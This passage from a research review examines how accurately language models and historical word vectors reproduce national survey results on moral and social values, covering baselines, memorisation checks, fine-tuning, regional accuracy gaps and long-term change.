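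An estimate based on no information can score high on some questions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, report the WVS answers from Andorra on interest in politics: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. An estimate of 25% for each option has a normalised Wasserstein similarity of 0.94 to those answers.

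The world average for each question is a harder baseline. Liu, Kaneko and Chu calculated how well the average human distribution matched each country and compared it with DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models they tested. The comparison was fair because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't told the country, so neither answer was tailored to it. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and matched some other rich countries better. For most countries the average was closer, especially for Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

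Answers from a neighbouring or culturally similar country can be a very good estimate of a country's own. Ramezani and Xu found that European countries' moral ratings in the WVS correlate at 0.94 with those of North American countries. Using North American answers to predict European ones would therefore work far better than GPT-3, which reached 0.41, although differences between topics raise both correlations. The country's own previous survey is often an even better estimate, because opinion usually varies less between waves than between countries. But a previous survey can also be badly wrong, as when Kenyans' disapproval of divorce fell by 29 points, and a model that detected such a shift would have added information that the old survey lacked.

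Researchers can also fit a regression that predicts opinion from a few facts about each country, such as income and religiosity. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, included this baseline in a study of 125 countries. The language models had to estimate people's guesses about what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. These guesses are beliefs about other people, not values, but the comparison works the same way. The regression and the language models received similar information, including age, education, religiosity, income and the share of people who said they would contribute themselves. Powdthavee and Geiger fitted the regression on 80% of the countries and tested it on the rest.

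| Method | Average error on test countries (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.6 |
| Ordinary regression | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.8 |

The best model did about as well as a simple regression, and the other three did worse. Powdthavee and Geiger also report a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's estimates and the survey for the gap between what people would do and what they think others would do. That correlation is less informative because the researchers gave Claude the first of these two quantities, so even a constant guess at the second could produce a correlation.

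In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), random forests, another standard statistical method, predicted survey answers slightly more accurately than language models did. The random forests were trained on large amounts of survey data, while the language models needed none, which is an advantage only where no suitable survey exists.

### Correct averages and the wrong spread

For predictions about individuals, the simplest baseline is to give everyone the most common answer to each question. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer six WVS questions as particular respondents from 12 countries, using a short description of each person. GPT-4o chose the respondent's actual answer 52.8% of the time, while this baseline would have been right 52.6% of the time.

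That baseline predicts no disagreement at all, which accuracy doesn't reveal. Ziaei therefore also calculated

spread retained = standard deviation of predicted answers ÷ standard deviation of human answers

The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3 further trained on answers to 15 other WVS questions. It was right 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the spread of the human answers, and only 11% for Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. In Kenya, respondents' actual answers averaged 3.4 on the 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of almost 3.

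A score for whole distributions can also miss a loss of spread. Fine-tuning improved the model's Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, but the spread the model retained fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Its answers moved closer to the right level while bunching together.

Some bunching is unavoidable when a model gives one best guess per person, because two Nigerians with the same description may disagree but will get the same guess. Ziaei calculates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would retain about 31% of the spread. The fine-tuned model retained less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict. Sampling its answers at a temperature of 1 barely helped. When GPT-4o instead gave a distribution for the wife-beating question and answers were drawn from it, the spread returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage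 points. Accuracy for individuals therefore partly conflicts with a realistic spread of opinion, which researchers need if they want to describe a society.

### Has the model read the results?

A survey is an independent check only if its results did not help produce the estimate. Language models learn from web pages, including those where Pew and the WVS publish their findings. Ramezani and Xu checked whether this explained GPT-3's relatively good match with Pew's 2013 survey. GPT-3 could generate sentences from the survey's website, so it had evidently seen them in training. But the scores it generated and the resulting country rankings differed from Pew's data.

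That makes it unlikely that GPT-3 had simply memorised Pew's table. It could still have learned the general findings from news reports, for example that the French are unusually relaxed about affairs. Ramezani and Xu give no figures for the check, and a result from GPT-3 is weak evidence about what much larger recent models have memorised.

A later test covers many more models but measures recall of the questions' wording, not of the answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 models to reproduce questionnaire items, given either the item's number or the preceding item. For 22 models, the rate of high recall was exactly 0%, and some models invented plausible items in Lithuanian. The test could not rule out that models had seen paraphrases or other translations. A model that cannot reproduce a question's wording may also have learned how most Egyptians answered it.

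Powdthavee and Geiger tested for recall by changing the facts in the prompt. When they attached a poor country's name to a rich country's data, or the reverse, the error changed by less than one point. They conclude that the models reasoned from the data rather than recalling a figure for the country. But this test only covers prompts that contain useful data. When the prompt gave only the country's name, Claude's error still averaged just 7.6 points, and the information behind its estimates must have come from training. Reversing the data on countries' own willingness to contribute also raised Claude's error by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, so the evidence for reasoning is weakest for Claude, the most accurate model.

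The training dates are a better clue to whether the models recalled the survey's results. Those results came out in February 2024. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, so it can't have included them unless an earlier draft was circulating. Given only country names, GPT-4o mini was off by 9.0 points, not much more than Claude (7.6) and Llama (8.1), whose data ended in mid-2024. Gemini, whose data ran to January 2025, did worst, at 13.0 points. The models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but this is not the pattern one would expect if recall explained their accuracy.

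Mistakes in published surveys could provide a sharper test of whether a model is repeating published results. Pew, for example, withdrew its figure of 14% for the share of Chinese people who think morality requires belief in God. A model that gave this figure would probably be repeating Pew's report.

Survey answers can also leak in through the prompt. Ziaei's descriptions of respondents included their positions on two value scales, and two of her six test questions were used to calculate those scales. She found the same trade-off between accuracy and spread when she excluded those two questions. Agreement between models is not an independent check either, because models share much of their training text. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models resembled one another about as much as the median model resembled humans (0.73 and 0.71 on the same similarity score).

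### Countries and questions left out of training

In a stronger design, researchers fine-tune a model on some of the survey's countries and questions, then test it on others. Withholding a country prevents the model from learning that country's answers during fine-tuning, but the model can still learn how people elsewhere answered the same question. Withholding the question as well prevents that, though neither step removes what the model learned before fine-tuning.

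Cao and colleagues applied this design to the WVS. They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions to reproduce the distribution of answers. Among the countries they withheld were eight in Africa, and the new questions were about politics. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a randomly chosen one. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, measured as one minus JSD, were:

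| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, wrong country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved predictions for unseen countries and unseen questions, with larger gains for the countries. But most of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country in the prompt. On familiar questions, the score for African countries rose by 0.231, and 0.176 of that remained when the prompt named the wrong country. On new questions, naming the right country added only 0.032. Averaged over all the tests, it added between 0.015 and 0.037 for the seven fine-tuned models, and almost nothing for most models before fine-tuning. The model had mainly learned how people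 in general spread their answers across the options. Its predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did.

Cao and colleagues compared their models with an average of the training countries, which scored only 0.509 for African countries on familiar questions. That is hard to believe because the fine-tuned model scored 0.826 there even with the wrong country in the prompt. A real average of 46 countries should come much closer to that, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models beat this baseline.

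The models also improved on questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, which they had not been trained on. Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for a group of medium-income countries that Cao and colleagues had withheld from training.

Ramezani and Xu had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.76 for 11 of the 55 WVS countries when these were withheld from training, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for four of the 19 topics when those were withheld. These are pooled correlations, so much of the gain for new countries may come from topic averages, which GPT-2 could learn from the other 44 countries. The smaller gain for new topics fits that explanation. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's agreement with the moral judgements of a separate group of English speakers from 0.80 to about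 0.7.

The most informative test of this kind covers only the United States. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions with answers from groups defined by traits such as education, income and party. They trained models on Pew questions, then tested them on other Pew topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For reference, they calculated that giving every option an equal share produced a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 on the new Pew topics. Resampling the human respondents produced 0.031, roughly the lowest distance any model could reach given survey noise.

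Llama 3 70B's distance from the survey results was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning. Prompting closed 27% of the gap between the equal-shares guess and the noise limit, and fine-tuning closed 57%. Without those two reference points, a reader could not tell whether 0.094 was nearly perfect or barely better than guessing. On the General Social Survey, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096, so the model had not merely learned Pew's style of question.

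Suh and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, used the group named in the prompt. After fine-tuning, its predictions for a given level of education matched people with similar schooling better than people with very different schooling, even for levels it had not trained on. The original model did not show this pattern. For age groups, none of which appeared in training, fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between the original model and the noise limit, almost as much as for familiar groups. It is unclear whether this would work as well for unseen countries, because an American model trained on American surveys starts with far more relevant text.

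### Predictions made before the survey

A model cannot recall a survey's results if the interviews took place after its training data ended. Unpublished results offer nearly the same protection if nobody has described them online. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) uses predictions made before the 2024 American presidential election. Researchers had asked 11 model configurations every day what percentage of voters would choose each answer in the coming exit polls, so the predictions can be compared with polls in chronological order.

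The eighth wave of the WVS makes a similar test possible across countries. Researchers could take a model whose training ended before a country's interviews, record its predictions, and compare them with the results. The model may still have been trained on the country's answers from the seventh wave, and where opinion has hardly changed, repeating those answers would be enough for a high score. The predictions would therefore have to be closer to the new answers than the old ones are. Testing whether a model gets the timing of change right requires a further control, such as shuffling the survey dates.

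## How well language models match surveys across countries

Between 2022 and 2025, the best reported correlation between a language model and the World Values Survey rose from about zero to 0.90. Models improved greatly in those years, but some of the rise came from changes in how researchers asked the questions and computed the scores. Most studies still find larger errors for poorer and non-Western countries, and raising a model's average score does not always narrow this gap.

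### The first tests, 2022 to 2024

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein ran one of the earliest tests, in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022). They turned questions from the WVS and from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures into prompts for multilingual models, and translated them into 13 languages, each standing for one culture. According to Ramezani and Xu, the models' answers did not correlate with the values of the countries where those languages are spoken. With only 13 cultures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

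Ramezani and Xu got better results with English-language models and separate topics. GPT-3's moral scores correlated with the WVS at 0.41 and with Pew's 2013 survey at 0.50. When GPT-3 chose from three answers instead, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66. For comparison, they scored 100 actions without naming a country, and those scores correlated at 0.85 with the judgements of 234 English speakers. The difference overstates how much less GPT-3 had learned about other countries, because almost everybody condemns many of the 100 actions, such as killing people.

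Other teams had trouble reproducing even the modest results for GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. Ramezani and Xu report correlations of 0.21 with the WVS and 0.47 with Pew for GPT-2 Large. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, used the same surveys and the same five pairs of phrases but found correlations of 0.01 and −0.26. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) had earlier found correlations with the WVS of 0.04 for the smallest GPT-2 and −0.07 for the medium one. A small version of the multilingual model BLOOM did best in that study, with some positive correlations.

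The teams differed in details such as how they coded missing answers. Papadopoulou and colleagues, for example, gave the lowest possible score to Pew respondents who refused to answer or said "it depends". Because such details can change the sign of the correlation, it is weak evidence of what GPT-2 had learned about any country.

Three other early studies examined which countries a model's default answers resemble most. Durmus and colleagues (2023) put WVS and Pew questions to a version of Claude. According to Johnson, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, sampled 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with answers from 65 nations. Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models' answers were closest to those from the United States and culturally similar countries, including those of Protestant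 Europe.

Default answers still lean towards the West. When Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe on the map (*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*). Any default answer has to fall somewhere on the map, so this doesn't show that the model lacks information about other countries. Testing for that requires a prompt that names them.

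### How the correlation reached 0.90

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments*, Mohammadi and colleagues tested about 20 models on the same 55 WVS countries and 19 topics as Ramezani and Xu. The results varied widely:

| Model | Correlation with WVS | Correlation with Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
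| Falcon 40B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Size doesn't determine the result, since a model with 9 billion parameters did far better than two with 70 billion. But the table is a poor measure of the models' knowledge. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rated each action directly on a scale from −1 to 1, while the open models' scores were based on word probabilities, and Mohammadi and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups. A model with no relevant knowledge should also score near zero over some 300 pairs of country and topic, so Llama 2's −0.60 probably reflects something other than moral judgement, such as how common the phrases are. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for percentages, its average match with the WVS was close to GPT-5's.

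*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) removed this inconsistency by applying both scoring methods to all 20 models. It also had the models reason step by step before giving a rating. The best models reached a correlation of about 0.90 with the WVS, again over 55 countries and 19 topics.

This is a pooled correlation, so differences between topics raise it, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Figures in Mohammadi and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* allow a rough check. In their version of the WVS data, the scores average −0.58 overall, and the variance between countries on a single topic averages 0.075. Divorce, at −0.15, is probably the most accepted of the 19 topics. If every topic's average lies between −1 and −0.15, the variance between topics cannot exceed (−0.15 + 0.58) × (−0.58 + 1), or 0.18. Someone who knew each topic's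 world average and nothing about individual countries would then reach at most

r = √(0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.075)) = 0.84

The real figure is probably much lower, because a variance of 0.18 would require every topic to be either condemned by everyone or as widely accepted as divorce. The best models in *EvalMORAAL* must therefore capture some differences between countries, and within-topic correlations would show how many.

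### The gap between Western and other countries

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri report an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because a correlation depends on how widely the survey scores vary as well as on how large the model's errors are. In a country whose people condemn most of the 19 actions, the scores lie close together, so errors of a given size lower the correlation more.

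Suppose a model's estimates equal the survey scores plus random errors with a variance of 0.05 everywhere. If the survey scores have a variance of 0.16 in Western countries and 0.04 elsewhere, the correlations will be √(0.16 ÷ 0.21) = 0.87 and √(0.04 ÷ 0.09) = 0.67. In this invented example, the correlation is lower outside the West even though the model is equally accurate in both groups. The average size of the errors in each region would be a better test of accuracy.

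Studies that compare whole distributions of answers avoid this problem and still find that models match some countries better than others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared DeepSeek-R1's default percentages on 144 WVS questions with the answers in 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the United States scored 0.897 and Chile 0.895, while Egypt scored 0.786 and Myanmar 0.788. The model, though made by a Chinese company, did not match China especially well. The ranking of countries by how well it matched them resembled GPT-4's.

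Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, probably because Slovaks and Mongolians are close to the world average rather than because DeepSeek-R1 had learned a lot about them. The average of all human answers matched both countries even better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

### Wealth, internet use and equal accuracy

Jian and colleagues named the country in the prompt, so their results come closer to measuring what models know about each country. They asked nine open models to answer 160 WVS questions as members of particular groups, such as young women in Iraq, and averaged the results across groups in each of 59 countries. Each model's average accuracy, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was between 0.54 and 0.74. The models did best on Australia, North America and Europe, and worse on Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

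Most of the models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better government, and for those that Hofstede's research classes as individualistic. These features tend to occur together, so the correlations can't show which of them matters, though a shortage of training text from poorer countries is a plausible cause. A second set of questions, from the International Social Survey Programme, produced the same main pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to the WVS.

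More than 95% of Iraqis trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted about 40% for both, which was too low for Americans and much further off for Iraqis. On more than half of all questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis'.

To compare how evenly models perform, Jian and colleagues calculate

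equality index = standard deviation of countries' accuracy ÷ average accuracy

A lower index means more equal accuracy. Higher average accuracy does not guarantee a lower index. GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, 0.739, but its index was fairly high, at 0.0486. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two largest models, was the least equal, at 0.0546. ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller and older model, was the most equal, at 0.0286.

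GLM-4-9B's index implies a standard deviation between countries of about 0.036, about as large as the biggest gain that any of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models made when the prompt named the right country.

A model with more equal accuracy across countries can still be less accurate for the countries at the bottom. ChatGLM3-6B's average accuracy was about 0.68, judging by the composite score that Jian and colleagues report. A country two standard deviations below the average would score about 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B and about 0.67 with the less equal GLM-4-9B. GLM-4-9B would therefore be more accurate for most poorly represented countries. Someone choosing a model for use in Iraq should look at its accuracy for Iraq, which neither the average nor the index provides.

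The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and Jian and colleagues used first-token probabilities, which have done badly in other tests. Still, Abels and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and other recent models. The usual prompts worked relatively well for Britain and significantly worse for countries less well represented in training data, such as Ghana. Tests of newer models often cover fewer countries. Abels and colleagues used ten, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 13. Daryani and colleagues covered 40 and found that recent models place countries fairly accurately on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

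### Errors on particular topics

Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable survey respondents outside the rich West considered eight topics: abortion, suicide, euthanasia, casual sex, the death penalty, political violence, parents beating children and a man beating his wife. For rich Western countries, it underestimated how acceptable respondents considered homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

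Many of these errors arose because the model scored countries too similarly. If a model gave both the Netherlands and Egypt a score of 0.2 for divorce, it would be 0.40 too low for the Dutch and 0.31 too high for the Egyptians. It would look biased against divorce in one country and in favour of it in the other, although its only fault was giving both the same score.

Mohammadi and colleagues found direct evidence that five small models, including GPT-2 and BLOOM, understate the differences between countries. The variance between countries on a topic averaged 0.075 in the WVS but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. Homosexuality, which divides countries more than almost any other topic, had a variance of 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in BLOOM's scores. When they asked the models whether people in two countries judge a topic similarly, the answers were right about half the time, no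 better than chance.

GPT-3 must have linked some countries with acceptance of violence in a way their people's answers don't support, because compression can't explain its errors on this topic. Wife-beating is one of the topics on which countries differ least, with a variance of 0.018, since people nearly everywhere condemn it. A model that gave every country the world average would be close to right. The prompt may be partly to blame, since a sentence beginning "In [Country]" can lead the model to draw on news about how often something happens there. Ramezani and Xu warn that a model with such errors could produce degrading stereotypes of whole societies.

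A later ranking of topics by difficulty, in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments*, is poor evidence that models misunderstand violence in particular. Averaged over all the models in the paper, the error was 0.95 for political violence, 0.92 for suicide and 0.84 for stealing, compared with about 0.4 for divorce and the death penalty. But the topics with large errors are mostly those on which survey scores are close to −1, and many of the models were so weak that their scores had little to do with the survey. A program that answered 0 to everything would also have a small error on divorce and a large one on stealing.

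It is unclear whether current models still make the specific errors on wife-beating and political violence. Abels and colleagues' 35 test questions cover neither topic, though they include divorce, suicide, bribery and tax evasion. The one newer result is from Ziaei's fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, which erred in the opposite direction from GPT-3. Its blanket answer of "never" made Kenyans, among others, look more opposed to wife-beating than they say they are. Models trained to be harmless may often err in this direction, but one fine-tuned model is not enough evidence of that.

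### Naming the country and changing the language

The easiest way to improve a model's estimate is to tell it which country the question is about. Tao and colleagues found that this brought the models they tested closer to the survey in more than 70% of countries, though some bias remained. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's results for China suggest that newer models benefit more:

| Model | No country named | China named | China named, prompt in Chinese | Five real survey results added, prompt in Chinese |
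|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.872 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

Naming China in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.003 and GPT-5's by 0.060. Switching the prompt to Chinese helped GPT-4 much more than naming the country did, but added almost nothing for GPT-5 once the prompt had named China. One likely reason is that GPT-5 can draw on its information about China in any language, whereas GPT-4 needed a prompt in Chinese to do so. Even adding five real survey results from China improved GPT-5's score by less than 0.01, so either the model already had most of the information they provided or it could not use them well.

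Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models on ten countries and found that switching to the country's language improved the match with survey answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had found no benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Durmus and colleagues tested a single model and used its word probabilities, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked models for percentages.

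Changing the prompt's language can also greatly change a model's answer to a single question. When WVS respondents had to choose between freedom and security, about 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. When Jian and colleagues described Jordanians to Qwen2.5-72B in English, it put all its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it put 79% on security, which is much closer to the survey result. The English estimate, that no Jordanian would choose security, shows how extreme first-token probabilities can be.

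Changing the prompt language does less to make accuracy more equal across countries. Jian and colleagues tried Chinese, Arabic and Spanish prompts in a comparison of 27 countries. For four models, the gains were fairly balanced across the languages. For the other four, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which then had the advantage that English-speaking countries had held before. Average accuracy could rise while the gap between countries stayed the same or grew.

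Further training on text in a language has similar limits. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with versions that other developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy improved for all six languages, but Arabic training raised it by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt, and lowered it by 1.2% for Jordan. Text from one Arab country is evidently not equally informative about another, even though they share a language.

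Training on preferences between answers, a common form of post-training, did not consistently improve accuracy or equality. This makes sense because such training rewards answers that raters like, and raters who want helpful or harmless replies have no reason to reward an accurate picture of Iraqi opinion. Models usually stayed closer to the survey when trained on preferences from humans than on preferences from another AI model.

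### Adding survey answers to the prompt

Models match a country's survey results better when they are given real survey answers from that country. Jian and colleagues showed models a group's answers to three related World Values Survey questions before asking the target question. Accuracy improved for most models. GLM-4-9B's equality index also fell by almost half, from 0.0486 to 0.0255, which means its accuracy became more even across groups.

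The method used to choose the three questions also mattered. A plain keyword search improved estimates most for poorer countries. In another version, the model first expanded the target question in its own words, and the search used that text. For Qwen2.5-7B, this strengthened the link between a country's wealth and the model's accuracy. On a question about trusting foreigners, the keyword search had improved the estimate for Mexico, but the expanded search moved it back towards the model's original, inaccurate answer. Letting a model help select its own evidence may therefore favour evidence that supports its original answer.

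Abels and colleagues extend the idea with personas, short descriptions of imaginary people that a model plays. Earlier studies often described a persona's age, sex or education. Abels and colleagues instead take a real WVS respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turn each answer into a sentence about that person's values. The model then answers other WVS questions as that person. Averaging the answers of many such personas gives an estimate for the country.

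The test covered ten countries and 12 models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families. Nine of the countries, including Japan, Sweden, Ghana and Jordan, were chosen from the outer edge of the map, where a model that leans towards one typical view should be least accurate. Asking a model to answer as an average person from a country moved its answers towards that country's, but not far enough. Personas built from values gave smaller errors for most combinations of model and country, with the largest improvements for countries such as Ghana. They were also more accurate than personas built from age, sex and similar facts.

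Describing someone as opposed to homosexuality can lead a model to give that person conservative views on everything. Results were better when the instructions for writing the value descriptions warned against such associations. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, which suggests that the descriptions already supplied most of what the models could infer from it.

Even so, the simulated answers were much more uniform than real ones. A higher temperature would spread them out but would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore multiply each probability by a second factor:

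new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × answer)

Here "answer" is the option's number on the scale, and β is set to restore the original average. T was chosen for each question using all the other questions, so the question being predicted did not influence the choice. The corrected answers had nearly the same spread as the human ones.

Both methods need survey data from the country whose values they estimate, so they can help predict answers to a new question where a survey already exists, but can't fill in a country that nobody has surveyed. Some of the test questions are close to the questions behind the personas. For example, how important God is to a person strongly predicts how important religion is to them and how often they attend services. An ordinary statistical model given the same ten answers might do as well, but Abels and colleagues compared personas only with other prompts. Their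 results are good evidence that describing values works better than naming a country, but they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the language model.

### Models that interpret images

Howard and colleagues tested six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They gave the models edited pictures that place the same person in different religious, national or economic settings, and asked what values the person probably holds. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the values in the 4.8 million answers by moral foundation, then compared the models' ranking of the settings with survey results on authority, loyalty and purity.

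No model matched the surveys consistently well. Qwen3.6-27B's ranking of nationalities correlated at 0.73 with the moral foundations questionnaire but only 0.18 with the WVS, although the two surveys agree closely on these three foundations. The highest correlations with the WVS were 0.50 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 0.45 for Molmo-7B. But these two models' answers varied almost as much within the same setting as between different settings, so their higher correlations may be largely luck.

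All six models got the relationship between income and respect for authority backwards. In the WVS, people with lower incomes express more confidence in the army, the police and strong leaders. The models' estimates of respect for authority and order were higher for people in richer settings, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.83. With only three income levels, one model could easily get the ranking backwards by chance, but it is much less likely that all six would. This may be partly because a wealthy setting suggests someone who has authority rather than someone who believes in obeying it.

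Neither larger nor newer models avoided this error. It appeared in all four sizes of InternVL3 that Howard and colleagues tested, from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters, and was stronger in Qwen3.6-27B (−0.83) than in the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (−0.50). When the researchers replaced the picture with a written description, the average correlation for four models weakened from −0.54 to −0.18. The models therefore probably learned some of the association from text, and the images strengthened it.

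A person's apparent ethnicity affected the results too. In comparing the values of people in poorer and richer settings, Gemma 3 put them in the same order as the WVS 85% of the time when the pictures showed a Black person, but only 19% of the time when they showed a Middle Eastern person. Three other models also did worse for Middle Eastern people than the 50% expected from guessing. Howard and colleagues suggest that the models may have attributed the same religious and family values to Middle Eastern people whatever the setting.

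Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the requests. Howard and colleagues think refusing may be the better response, because even a model that ranks groups exactly as the surveys do has no good basis for inferring one person's values from a photograph.

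## How well text and language models track change over decades

A value estimate can rank countries correctly today and still be wrong about how their values have changed. Testing whether it tracks change requires estimates for several dates and surveys that asked the same question more than once. No such surveys exist for most of the period that old books and newspapers cover.

### One set of word vectors per decade

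Researchers can follow a word's associations over time by sorting a corpus by date and computing separate word vectors for each period, known as diachronic word vectors. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used vectors from English texts in Google Books, with one set for each of the 20 decades from 1800 to 1999. Each set has its own arbitrary orientation, so researchers have to rotate the sets into alignment before comparing "slavery" in the 1850s with "slavery" in the 1990s.

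Xie and colleagues took virtue and vice words from a dictionary based on moral foundations theory and averaged the vectors of each group. They then measured how far the word they were studying lay from the two averages:

probability of positive = e^(−distance to virtues) ÷ (e^(−distance to virtues) + e^(−distance to vices))

If "slavery" is 1.0 from the virtues and 1.4 from the vices in one decade, the probability is 0.60. If the distances are reversed in a later decade, it is 0.40. Repeating the calculation for every decade shows how moral sentiment changes over time.

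In the results, "slavery" starts near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moves towards vice, with a drop around the time of the American Civil War in the 1860s. "Democracy" becomes more positive. Both curves are historically plausible, but some others are harder to interpret because the words changed meaning, which can move a curve even if nobody's values change. For example, "gay" came to mean homosexual only in the 1930s. "Propaganda", which had the steepest fall towards vice among 10,000 common nouns, once referred to spreading the Catholic faith.

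Xie and colleagues also tested the method by removing each dictionary word in turn and having the program classify it as a virtue or a vice. The program was right 90% of the time with vectors from the 1990s and 89% on average across all decades, so virtue words also cluster together in old books. For nearly 12,300 words, the estimates from the vectors correlated at 0.43 with modern ratings of how pleasant the words are.

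Their only comparison with a survey of moral opinion used vectors from the 1990s and Pew's 2013 data on eight topics. They found a visible correspondence, but with eight topics a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The comparison is also between topics at one point in time, so it can show that contraception ranks above extramarital affairs in both the books and the survey, but not that the curve for either topic follows a change in opinion.

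### Checks against a census and a survey of life satisfaction

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, tests change over time by comparing word vectors from a century of American text with census data. It found that the link between women and particular occupations in the vectors changed along with the share of women who did those jobs.

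The match between census data and word vectors from different decades is good evidence that the vectors track real social change. But a census counts workers, so vectors can match it closely without measuring anyone's opinion of working women.

Hills, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, developed an index that researchers can compare with survey answers. It uses ratings of how good or bad individual words make people feel. For each year and country, the index is the average rating of the words in that year's books, with common words counting more:

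index = sum of (rating × frequency) ÷ sum of frequencies

In an extended version from 2019, Hills and colleagues compared the index with the Eurobarometer, a survey that has asked Europeans about their life satisfaction since 1973. They had 104 pairs of annual figures for Britain, Germany and Italy up to 2009. They subtracted each country's average from both measures so that lasting differences between countries could not produce a correlation. The remaining movements correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.36 for national income per person and life satisfaction. The relationship persisted when they also removed either the movements shared by all three countries or each country's long-term trend.

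Value estimates need this kind of test, but the result has limited bearing on them because life satisfaction is not a value and the test covers only three countries. The 104 pairs also contain less information than 104 independent pairs would, since one year usually resembles the next.

The index goes back to 1820, but the survey covers only its last 37 years, and the relationship between them may have been different earlier. In Germany in the 1940s, for example, censors suppressed negative accounts of the Nazi regime, so the index probably makes the country look happier than it was. Hills and colleagues cautioned in 2015 against long-term analysis because written texts have varied so much over time.

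### When the mix of books changes

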